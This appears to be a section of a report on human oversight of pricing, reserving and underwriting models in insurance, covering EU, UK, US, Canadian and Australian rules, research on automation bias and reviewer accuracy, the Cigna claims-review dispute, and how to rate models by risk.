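The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include life and health pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). Once the duties apply, a firm that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

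A life insurer should use the extra 16 months to prepare, because a quotation system that can't record an override or revert to manual underwriting may take a year or more to rebuild.

### Other insurance AI in Europe, and the doubt about GLMs

For AI that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, such as motor pricing models, the main text is EIOPA's opinion of 6 August 2025. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors and states that it contains no new requirements. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to AI, and it has no starting date because that law already binds insurers.

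In its section on human oversight, EIOPA asks for effective internal controls throughout the life of an AI system, with written responsibilities and a procedure for escalating problems. Board members answer for the firm's overall use of AI and need to know enough about it to do so. The compliance and audit functions check that the firm uses AI lawfully, and the data protection officer checks that it handles personal data lawfully. The actuarial function controls the AI systems in its area, such as those used to calculate technical provisions (the insurance-law term for reserves). Staff need training suited to their roles. A firm may outsource some of the oversight work but stays responsible for it.

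EIOPA's opinion doesn't specify how many reviewers a firm needs or how often they should review a model. EIOPA expects little of firms when a system hardly affects customers or the firm itself, and more as the possible harm grows. In an annex that is only illustrative, it suggests that firms record how often they review or retrain their higher-risk models, which would at least require them to choose a frequency. In August 2027, two years after the opinion's publication, EIOPA plans to look at how national supervisors are applying it.

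It isn't clear whether a GLM counts as AI under these rules. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions. In a footnote, EIOPA quotes European Commission guidelines that exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, both of which are GLMs, from this definition because those uses do not go beyond "basic data processing".

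The passage is about systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation. A GLM that learns from past deaths which applicants are likely to die early does something different, and arguably infers its predictions from data just as a GBM does. An insurer may therefore be wrong to conclude from the passage that regression, as a long-established method, isn't AI.

Doubt about whether a GLM counts as AI makes little difference for motor insurance, since insurance law calls for sensible governance of any mathematical model. It matters much more for life insurance, because from December 2027 the insurer has to meet every high-risk duty if its GLM is AI and none of them if it isn't. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition. Until it does, a life insurer would be wise to meet the human oversight duties for its GLMs. This should cost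 fairly little, because an underwriter can already see each factor in the price and replace it. The Act's other duties, such as technical documentation and registration, would cost more, and a firm might reasonably take legal advice before accepting those.

### When a decision counts as automated despite a person's involvement

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions about individuals whatever kind of model is used. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An insurer may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, allowed by law, or made with the customer's explicit consent. The rules are stricter for health data, where the insurer will usually need explicit consent.

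For decisions that rest on contract or consent, the customer can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The amount of review therefore depends largely on how many customers ask. If 0.5% of the motor insurer's 200,000 policyholders did so each year, staff would have 1,000 cases to review. But these requests, like complaints, will usually not reveal that a model overcharges a whole group by a few per cent.

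The EU's data protection authorities suggested in guidelines of 2018 that personalised prices could have a significant enough effect if they were so high that they effectively barred someone from a product. A quote of £6,000 to a young driver who needs a car for work might meet that test, but a £20 difference in a motor premium probably would not.

Under the same guidelines, human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A firm therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely pass on the model's result.

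The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case said a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also worried that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

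The ruling affects insurers that buy scores. Suppose a vendor scores applicants for health cover and the insurer declines nearly everyone who scores below 30. The vendor may then be making automated decisions under Article 22, even though an underwriter at the insurer signs every refusal. If the underwriter weighs the score against medical reports and often accepts people below 30, the case that the vendor is making the decisions is much weaker.

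The court gave no percentage separating the two situations. An insurer's own override records are useful evidence, but a low override rate is as ambiguous in court as it is in monitoring. If underwriters changed the price in only 60 of the 6,000 motor renewals they saw in a year, a lawyer could argue that they were rubber-stamping. The insurer would have a stronger case if it could show what the underwriters examined in each renewal and how long they took.

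SCHUFA does not bind UK courts, because the judgment came after Brexit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in UK law with provisions that depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Lawyers will probably argue about "meaningful" in much the same way.

### Supervisors in North America, Australia and elsewhere

US states regulate insurance, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) coordinates them. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which states can issue to their insurers. It tells insurers how to apply existing laws on governance and unfair trade practices. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* points out that the bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation. Some states have gone further and written their own rules.

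Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for the responsible use of AI systems, with controls that match the risk to consumers. The insurer assesses that risk by considering, among other things, how far people are involved in the final decision. Human involvement is therefore a reason for lighter controls elsewhere, and the bulletin doesn't require it in every case. This gives insurers an incentive to overstate human involvement, so supervisors should ask for evidence of what the reviewers do.

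The NAIC has also been testing a tool to help state examiners ask for such evidence. In *Leveraging Actuarial Guardianship for AI Governance*, Nibbelin (2026) reports from a March actuarial conference that the tool covers which AI systems an insurer uses, who governs them and how the insurer manages their risks. Niittuinperä mentions an NAIC study of AI use in 12 states, due to finish at the end of September 2026. Insurers had asked for the pilot to be voluntary, according to InsuranceNewsNet. Until the NAIC adopts the tool for general use, it is a trial set of questions and creates no duty to review anything.

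Canada's Guideline E-23 is firmer, although it is also an expectation, not a law. From 1 May 2027, OSFI will expect the insurers and banks it supervises to keep an inventory of their models, rate each one for risk, and match the depth of review and approval to the rating. The guideline covers traditional models as well as AI, so insurers don't have to decide whether a GLM counts as AI to know that it applies.

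The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published an application paper on AI in July 2025. Like other application papers, it gives supervisors advice and examples but sets no new requirements. An insurer can use it to predict what its supervisor may ask, including whether people oversee AI in proportion to its risk. Niittuinperä reports that the IAIS has since given its members a report on uses of AI agents and is working this year on who is responsible for what AI does.

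APRA (2026), Australia's prudential regulator, wrote to the industry about AI on 30 April. Insurers must already meet its general standards on risk management and, since July 2025, on operational risk, which also cover important suppliers. In notes from May, Niittuinperä describes Australia as having few AI-specific rules and a supervisor that focuses on governance and whether boards have the right skills.

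The UK's prudential regulator has taken a similar approach. According to Niittuinperä, its expectations for capital models in Supervisory Statement SS1/24 also require testing of AI models. The regulator has begun to discuss insurers' use of AI with auditors.

The International Actuarial Association's AI task force has compared the rules in seven places. Niittuinperä summarises the frameworks as well developed in the EU, China, the US and Singapore, and less developed in Canada and especially in the UK and Australia. This ranking is too low for Canada, at least for insurers, because E-23 gives a chief actuary more practical help with model reviews than the NAIC bulletin does, even though Canada has fewer laws specifically about AI.

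### Should the law require a person in every decision?

Some legislators want a simpler rule requiring a person to approve certain decisions before they take effect. US insurers and regulators often call this a "human-in-the-loop" mandate.

The disagreement among American officials is partly about who should write such a rule. Nibbelin describes friction between the states and the federal government, particularly over these mandates. Jon Godfread, North Dakota's insurance commissioner, warned that broad federal rules covering many industries could undermine the analytics and solvency protections that insurance already has. He believes that state regulation can deal with bad actors and technical failures, and that the company and its board are responsible for a decision. Nibbelin reports no objection from him to human review itself. The article does not show how many other commissioners agree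 with him.

One argument for a mandate is that a firm under pressure to cut costs can persuade itself that almost any amount of review is "appropriate", and a customer has no way of checking, whereas a fixed rule is easier to enforce. Will Melofchik, who heads a national body of state insurance legislators, told the same conference that lawmakers are most worried about cancellations, refusals to renew and large changes in premium. Nibbelin also cites a car rental case in which software faults led to customers being billed thousands of dollars, and argues that a person at the final stage could have limited the damage.

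That example supports only part of the case. A reviewer would probably stop a rental bill for thousands of dollars because it looks wrong to anyone, but a motor premium that is 9% too high looks normal. If the motor insurer had to spend five minutes checking each of its 200,000 renewals, it would need about 16,700 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time underwriters, and they would still miss the 9% error. Checking only the 3% of renewals with the largest increases would take 500 hours and would focus on prices that a person has some chance of recognising as wrong.

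A narrow mandate for serious decisions about individuals therefore seems reasonable, particularly for cancellations, where one mistake can leave a family uninsured. Legislators are also considering bills that would let customers check some of these decisions themselves. For example, an insurer that refused to renew a policy because of an aerial photograph of a roof would have to show the owner the photograph and allow perhaps 60 to 90 days for repairs. The owner knows whether a dark patch is damage or the shadow of a tree, but an underwriter in another state doesn't.

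A uniform mandate for pricing would do less good and might do harm. An insurer that had to pay ten people to approve quotes might well cut the two actuaries who compare actual with expected claims, the ones who could find the 9%. The mandate would change little for reserving, since an actuary generally reviews the figures already.

### Which rules name an amount

The main texts compare as follows:

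| Text | Force | Applies from | Models covered | Amount of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law | 2 December 2027 for insurance | Life and health pricing and risk assessment for individuals | "Commensurate" with risk, autonomy and context |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Law | May 2018 | Any that make significant decisions about people without real human involvement | When the customer asks |
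| EU insurance law (Solvency II) | Law | 2016 | All, with extra rules for capital models | A "regular cycle" of validation for capital models; a yearly actuarial report to the board |
| TAS 100 | Binds UK actuaries | July 2023 | Models in technical actuarial work | Sufficient controls and testing |
| ASOP 56 | Binds US actuaries | October 2020 | All types | The actuary's judgement |
| ISAP 1 | Binds only where adopted | Set by each adopting body | All that support decisions | Proportionate; peer review "if at all" |
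| EIOPA opinion | Supervisor's expectation | August 2025 | AI outside the Act's banned and high-risk groups | Proportionate |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Supervisor's expectation | 1 May 2027 | All types | Matched to the model's risk rating |
| NAIC bulletin | Expectation in states that issue it | Varies by state | AI systems | Matched to the risk to consumers |
| IAIS paper | Advice to supervisors | July 2025 | AI systems | Proportionate |
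| IAA framework | Educational | November 2025 | AI models | None required |

Solvency II requires the actuarial function to report to the board at least once a year, which is one of the few numerical requirements in the table. An actuarial function could meet this requirement without examining any pricing models that year.

The AI Act specifies exactly how much review is needed in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Legislators could set a number because each case has a single question with a right answer, and two people can look at the same photograph. An actuary has nothing equivalent to check a tail factor against. An insurer could still use two actuaries for its largest reserving judgements,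 provided that the second chooses a factor before seeing the first one's answer.

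## Do human reviewers catch a model's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of a model's errors, but they miss many and sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one. They do best when they have relevant information that the model lacks, and they struggle when errors are rare and nobody tells them what they missed. Much of the evidence comes from airport security, hiring and sales forecasting, so it is more useful for understanding how review fails than for estimating the percentage of errors an actuary would find.

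### Automation bias

Researchers were studying automation bias, or overreliance on automated outputs, long before insurers used machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch for faults, which people do badly. Even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, so they are less prepared to take over when the automation fails.

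Something similar could happen in reserving. An actuary who used to choose 40 tail factors a quarter, and now only approves an AI agent's choices, gets much less practice. After a few years she may find it harder to notice that a factor of 1.02 is too low.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the later research and describes two kinds of mistake. People overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or they follow advice that is wrong. An underwriter makes the first mistake if she misses a modified engine that the pricing model ignored, and the second if she accepts a price that other evidence contradicts. Both experts and novices made these mistakes, and training and instructions did not prevent them. Many of the experiments simulated flying or process control, where people had several things to do at once. An actuary with a week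 to study one reserve is better placed than the people in those experiments, but an underwriter with a queue of quotes may not be.

An underwriter may accept a model's output for reasons other than laziness. If the model is right in 99 cases out of 100, accepting everything makes her right 99% of the time and lets her finish early. But she then misses all of the model's errors, which the insurer employs her to catch.

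### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People also miss rare things when they have no automated advice to rely on. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

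The effect gets worse as targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested airport staff in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* and found that professional training doesn't remove the problem.

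People seem to miss rare targets partly because they get used to answering "nothing there" and do so faster and faster. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many of the misses disappear if people can correct their last answer. Boredom may be another cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. Their rare targets appeared in 10% of trials, and most insurers would hope that pricing errors are much rarer than that.

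According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues once tried seven changes to a search task to help people find rare targets. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. Detection improved only when the researchers inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but people then also raised more false alarms.

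Experiments published in January 2026 point the same way. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the researchers scattered known targets through the task and gave feedback after each one, and people then missed fewer of the rare targets. But the improvement depended on how often the matching kind of target had appeared among the planted ones. An insurer that planted wrong car values among its underwriters' cases might therefore get underwriters who are good at spotting wrong car values and not much better at spotting wrong postcodes. (Planted errors also have a separate use, as a way to measure how many errors reviewers find.)

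The percentages from these experiments don't transfer to insurance. A volunteer has a few seconds to search an image that either contains a tool or doesn't, while an actuary may have days and can ask for more data. The experiments are most relevant to errors that a person would recognise on sight, such as a £15,000 car entered as £150,000. They have little relevance to a systematic error such as the 9% overcharge for young drivers, which an underwriter would miss even if it affected half the quotes she read.

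### Do people and models do better together?

A reviewer can also introduce errors. Suppose a model gets 900 decisions out of 1,000 right, and a reviewer working alone would get 800 right. She checks all of the model's decisions, with these results:

| | Model was right (900) | Model was wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 840 stay right | 60 stay wrong |
| Reviewer overrides | 60 become wrong | 40 become right |

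She has found 40 of the 100 errors, so her detection rate (the share of real errors that she finds) is 40%. She can show her manager 40 corrected mistakes. But the final total is 880 correct decisions, more than she would have made alone but fewer than the model would have made without her.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

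The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people working alone. However, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

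That second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and they mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. Some of the numbers may be wrong because agents extracted them, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. The finding is still fairly convincing because two almost separate sets of experiments, with different technology, gave the same pattern.

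An insurer that reports "our underwriters price more accurately with the model" has made the easier comparison, between underwriters with the model and underwriters without it. It should also compare the underwriters' final prices with the model's own prices, which it can do only if it has kept both.

The results also depend on which partner is stronger. In the 2024 analysis, combinations did better than the stronger partner alone when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. In 2026, people gained most over working alone when the AI was stronger. These findings are compatible because a weaker partner gains a lot from a stronger one's help but can also make the stronger one's results worse. For the motor insurer in the earlier examples, the GBM is probably better at pricing an ordinary hatchback and the underwriter better at pricing a home-built kit car, so sending her more hatchbacks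 could make their prices less accurate.

### Professionals who overrule a model

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on how professionals use a model's advice. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit or played a game in which they could repay a loan. The researchers paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

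About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw ratings from a model that used gender and nationality, and the rest saw ratings from a "fair" model that left both out. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the first model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two models equally, but not very much. Even when a model put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model's recommendation, but participants with a model earned no more than those without one.

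Yet the models still affected who was chosen. Professionals without a model tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the other model participants favoured men instead. The model that used nationality also made participants less likely to choose Italians. A slight influence on each choice was enough to produce these effects because it acted in the same direction across nearly 6,000 choices, 12 from each of 477 people. A participant reviewing her own 12 choices would have had little chance of noticing it.

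The Commission's summaries of this study could give different impressions. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow a discriminatory model as a fair one, which sounds like automation bias. Both statements are accurate, but Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a model's advice. Reviewers can evidently reject a lot of good advice and still absorb some of a model's bias.

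The experiment is closer to an underwriter's decision to accept or refuse an applicant than to reserving. The participants had relevant jobs, but they earned only a few euros each, had no colleagues to consult and would never meet the applicants, so they may have been less careful than at work. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a model, and feedback on whether they had been right. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen volunteers are too few to generalise from, but underwriters whose employers want more sales may be similarly reluctant.

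### When overrides help

Sales forecasters' work is closer to an actuary's, because they start with a statistical forecast and decide whether to change it. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies with actual sales. The forecasters' changes improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies.

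*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that forecasters at these British-based companies changed 75% of the statistical forecasts on average. At the three companies where this helped, it reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Lowering forecasts helped much more than raising them, and over a third of the increases moved the forecast in the wrong direction. If the companies had allowed only reductions, the improvement would have been more than 20 points.

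Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference between large and small changes to the forecaster's reasons for making them. A forecaster who makes a large change can expect awkward questions if it goes wrong, so she usually has solid information, such as news of a promotion that isn't in the software's data. Small changes are often a reaction to random movements in the sales graph. The problem with increases was optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged.

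The same distinction is useful in reserving. Suppose an agent sets a tail factor of 1.020 for the £100 million motor class, and the actuary changes it to 1.022 because that feels about right. She raises the reserve by £200,000 without any information the agent lacked. If she has heard that the claims department began paying faster in June, she has a good reason to make a much bigger change to the growth factors. Actuaries are probably tempted to adjust in a different direction from sales forecasters, since optimism about profit leads to lower reserves. A careful firm would therefore ask for more evidence when an override reduces a reserve, although studies of sales forecasts can't establish that actuaries share the bias.

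When forecasters at the fourth company, a retailer, raised a forecast, the average error more than doubled, from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which is naturally higher than the most likely sales, and they called both numbers "forecasts". An insurer could make the same mistake. Suppose an actuary raises a best estimate of £22 million to £25 million as a safety margin, and claims come in at £22 million. The £3 million difference is the margin she added, but anyone who later checks her record will count it as an error unless she wrote down which figure she was estimating.

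Written reasons would help in other ways too, but firms are bad at keeping them. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies claimed to record why they had changed forecasts, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. A consultant also told them that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early on and approve later ones with little scrutiny. This is only an anecdote, but a reserving committee could discuss the largest class first without any extra work.

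Sales forecasters find out within weeks or months whether they were right, while the actuary who chose the tail factor may wait ten years. If forecasters make so many pointless changes even with quick feedback, it would be optimistic to assume that actuaries make fewer.

### Review in name only at Cigna

All of these people at least looked at their cases. In 2023, ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at the health insurer Cigna often had not. Cigna handled claims with a simple matching program called PxDx, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. If the claim was for something not on the list, a company doctor signed the refusal. Former employees said the doctors did this in batches without opening the patients' files.

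Internal documents showed that doctors had refused over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna disputes this account. It called the reporters' work "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively cheap procedures. Cigna also says that patients are not denied care because the review takes place after treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. That may be true, but a patient can still be billed for the treatment. The timing of the review also doesn't explain the 1.2 seconds, and ProPublica says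 the company did not answer detailed questions about its figures.

The courts have not settled the matter. At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action against Cigna go ahead. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to the named plaintiffs but let them try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The case was still open in August 2026, when the two sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

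Nobody knows how many of the refusals were wrong. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 blood test as not medically necessary, although the test had found the vitamin deficiency his doctor suspected. The patient, himself a doctor, lost his first appeal to Cigna, and an outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Few people persist like this, and one Cigna document estimated that only 5% would appeal. A doctor who doesn't open a file can't find an error in it. An insurer with a similar process would have a signature on every decision but would catch almost none of the mistakes that only the file reveals.

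### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. He writes that most of the research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight that these rules require. Yet officials who believe that a person will catch the errors feel safe adopting an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, he argues, and when it harms someone, they and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it.

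Both problems could arise at an insurer. An approval committee might hesitate over a vendor's secret model, then accept it on condition that an underwriter reviews each refusal. The condition reassures the committee, but the underwriter has no information with which to judge the model. If the insurer discovers two years later that the model has been rejecting good customers, the underwriter could be blamed because she signed every refusal.

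Green wants a public body to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it adopts either. He does not conclude that institutions should drop oversight and trust the algorithm. An insurer could apply Green's test by counting a review as a control only after someone has shown that it finds errors.

The usual reply is that researchers have mostly studied reviewers working under bad conditions, and that reviewers would do better with enough time, proper information, real authority and the right incentives. The EDPS takes roughly this position in its list of what an overseer needs. The sales forecasters offer some support, since their judgement improved accuracy at three companies, and by a lot when they had good information.

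Green is more convincing where people review individual outputs, because good conditions for review are expensive and a firm that bought a model to save money is unlikely to pay for them. His argument is weaker against independent validation. A validator who compares total predicted claims with total actual claims for 10,000 young drivers can see an error in the totals, without having to stay alert for a rare one among thousands of normal prices. Green's proposal also relies on people examining evidence before an institution adopts an algorithm, which is much closer to a validator's job than to an underwriter's.

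### Which conditions make a difference

The evidence is strongest that reviewers improve on a model when they have relevant information it lacks. This explains why forecasters' large changes worked better than small ones, and it fits the 2024 finding that people improve on AI when they are better at the task themselves. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this may not be cause and effect. An insurer can give the underwriter information the model didn't have, such as photographs of the car or a phone call with the customer. An underwriter who sees only the model's inputs is unlikely to add much.

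Reviewers need enough time, as the Cigna case shows, but more time doesn't automatically help. Forcing volunteers to slow down did not help them find more of the rare targets. An actuary who spends an extra day reviewing the same table of growth factors may do no better. The extra day is worthwhile if she spends it adding up the claims handlers' estimates or reading a sample of files.

General training has a poor record. It did not prevent automation bias in the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, and newly trained airport screeners still missed rare targets. In the Joint Research Centre's study, participants who were warned about a discriminatory model followed it no less than the fair one. Practice with feedback works better, at least for errors similar to those practised. A firm should probably spend less of its training budget on presentations about automation bias and more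 on showing reviewers which errors they recently missed.

The authority to overrule a model lets a reviewer act on an error but doesn't help her find it. Participants in the hiring and lending experiment could overrule the model whenever they liked, and most would have earned more if they had overruled it less often. Reviewers still need this authority, but firms should check how they use it.

The remaining idea is that reviewers should make their own judgement before they see the model's. Neither the forecasting study nor the Joint Research Centre's experiment tested this. The professionals in the experiment stated their general preferences in advance, but they saw the model's ratings alongside each pair of applicants. The reasoning is still persuasive. An actuary who sees a tail factor of 1.02 first has to come up with an objection to it. If she chose 1.05 before seeing it, she has a £3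 million difference to explain on the £100 million class, and explaining it may reveal something that she or the agent overlooked.

Judging first takes longer, so it makes sense only for the choices that matter most. It also works badly if the actuary uses exactly the same payment data as the agent, because both could then choose the same wrong factor. She should write her figure down before she opens the agent's report. Otherwise, once she has seen 1.02, she will find it very easy to believe she would have chosen something close to it.

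## How should the amount of oversight depend on the stakes?

The more harm a model could do in its actual use, and the harder that harm would be to undo, the more closely people should oversee it. Insurers usually do this by giving each model a model risk rating of high, medium or low. The rating determines how thoroughly people test the model, who approves it and how often someone looks at its results.

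### How a firm makes a rating

The model owner describes what the model does, who acts on its output and what would happen if the output were wrong. Someone then grades the model against a list of criteria. IAA gives examples of criteria in its governance framework, and EIOPA gives a longer list in its 2025 opinion. The indicators in the opinion's Annex I come from EIOPA (2021), a report by its expert group on digital ethics. The criteria fit under five headings:

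| Heading | IAA's examples | EIOPA's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to customers | Effects on pricing, underwriting, claims and fair treatment | Number of customers, their vulnerability, what they could lose, discrimination, influence on their behaviour, profiling, monitoring, sensitive data, compulsory or essential cover |
| Harm to the insurer | Financial loss; effects on reserves, solvency and capital | Business continuity, finances, legal duties, reputation |
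| Autonomy | Level of autonomy | How far the system acts alone; automated decisions with legal or similar effects |
| Opacity | Complexity, limited explainability, reliance on outside data or systems | Complexity, combined datasets, new methods, outsourced data or models |
| Reversibility | Not listed | Only indirectly, for example whether a workaround exists |

The expert group describes what high, medium and low mean for most indicators. Motor, health and household insurance count as high because they are compulsory or essential. Travel insurance counts as medium and mobile phone cover as low. A complex model counts as high because nobody can test it exhaustively.

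Reversibility should be assessed as a separate factor when judging the stakes. An insurer can refund a customer it overcharged, but it can't easily help someone who gave up his job because he was wrongly refused car insurance and couldn't drive to work. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) grades AI agents on reversibility, autonomy and how much a failure could affect.

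Firms then have to combine the grades into one rating. EIOPA's expert group uses a grid of severity against likelihood, where high severity with medium likelihood is a high risk and high severity with low likelihood is a medium risk. In *EIOPA Consultation*, its reply to a draft of the opinion, the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE) objected to the terms "severity" and "likelihood" because they could lead firms to put numbers on risks that are better judged qualitatively.

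Averaging is more dangerous than the grid because it can hide a single high score. Suppose a firm scores a model from 1 to 3 on twelve criteria and gives it eleven 1s and one 3. The average is 14 ÷ 12, or about 1.2, which looks low even if the 3 is for leaving families without cover. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for AI agents, averages twelve scores but also keeps the highest one for the final rating. EIOPA's expert group would let a firm treat one indicator as enough for a high rating.

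The motor insurer from the earlier examples could take the higher of the two harm grades as the rating. The other three headings could then raise that rating but never lower it.

Rating a model by its risk before any controls stops the insurer from counting its own controls twice. If an insurer rated a model as low-risk because an underwriter checks its output, it could then use the low rating to justify removing the underwriter's check. OSFI ties the rating to this risk before controls, which it calls inherent risk, and calls the risk that remains after controls residual risk. EIOPA's expert group also asks how likely a failure would be without adequate governance.

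### What the rating changes

The IAA expects firms to have stricter requirements for high-risk models and says that low-risk ones typically need minimal independent oversight. It leaves the details to each firm. The motor insurer might choose these:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | A colleague runs a short list of tests | Someone outside the team tests the main risks | Full independent validation |
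| Approval | Model owner | Head of pricing and a risk manager | Approval committee |
| Monitoring | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly, with automatic alerts |
| Outputs a person sees | About 50 a year | Unusual cases and a quarterly sample | Every output if there are few; otherwise unusual cases and a monthly sample |

A model's rating alone is a poor guide to how often to monitor it. A reserving model may put more money at risk than the faulty data feed in the earlier example, but checking it daily would be pointless if new figures arrive once a quarter.

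*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, keeps monitoring tiers separate from ratings of importance. It assigns the tier by fixed rules instead of numerical weights, and calls for evidence that the firm would detect a fault before harm begins. In its example schedule, the top tier has a daily automatic check and a weekly human review, and permission to use the system lasts at most 90 days. The bottom tier has a monthly check and a yearly review. Nobody has tested whether this schedule prevents more harm than others, so an insurer should treat the intervals as a starting point.

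### One motor model in three uses

The same model can deserve different risk ratings depending on its use. The Actuaries Institute's *Understanding Australia's AI6*, an article on Australia's voluntary AI guidance, rates an example motor pricing model as low-risk when it gives indicative quotes, medium-risk when it sets premiums with human oversight, and high-risk when it refuses applicants automatically.

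For the motor insurer's GBM, the rule above gives slightly different results:

| | Indicative quotes | Setting premiums | Refusing applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The website shows a rough price, and the GLM sets the real one | The GBM sets the price, and underwriters see about 3% of renewals | The website turns away anyone whose expected claims cost is above £2,000 |
| Harm to customers | Low | High | High |
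| Harm to the insurer | Low | High | Medium |
| Autonomy | Low | High | High |
| Opacity | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of undoing harm | Low | Medium | High |
| Rating | Low | High | High |

Opacity is the only heading with the same grade in all three columns, because only opacity depends mainly on the algorithm. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), a paper on safety-critical uses of complex models, explains that the algorithm alone isn't enough for a rating because a wrong prediction does no harm until someone acts on it.

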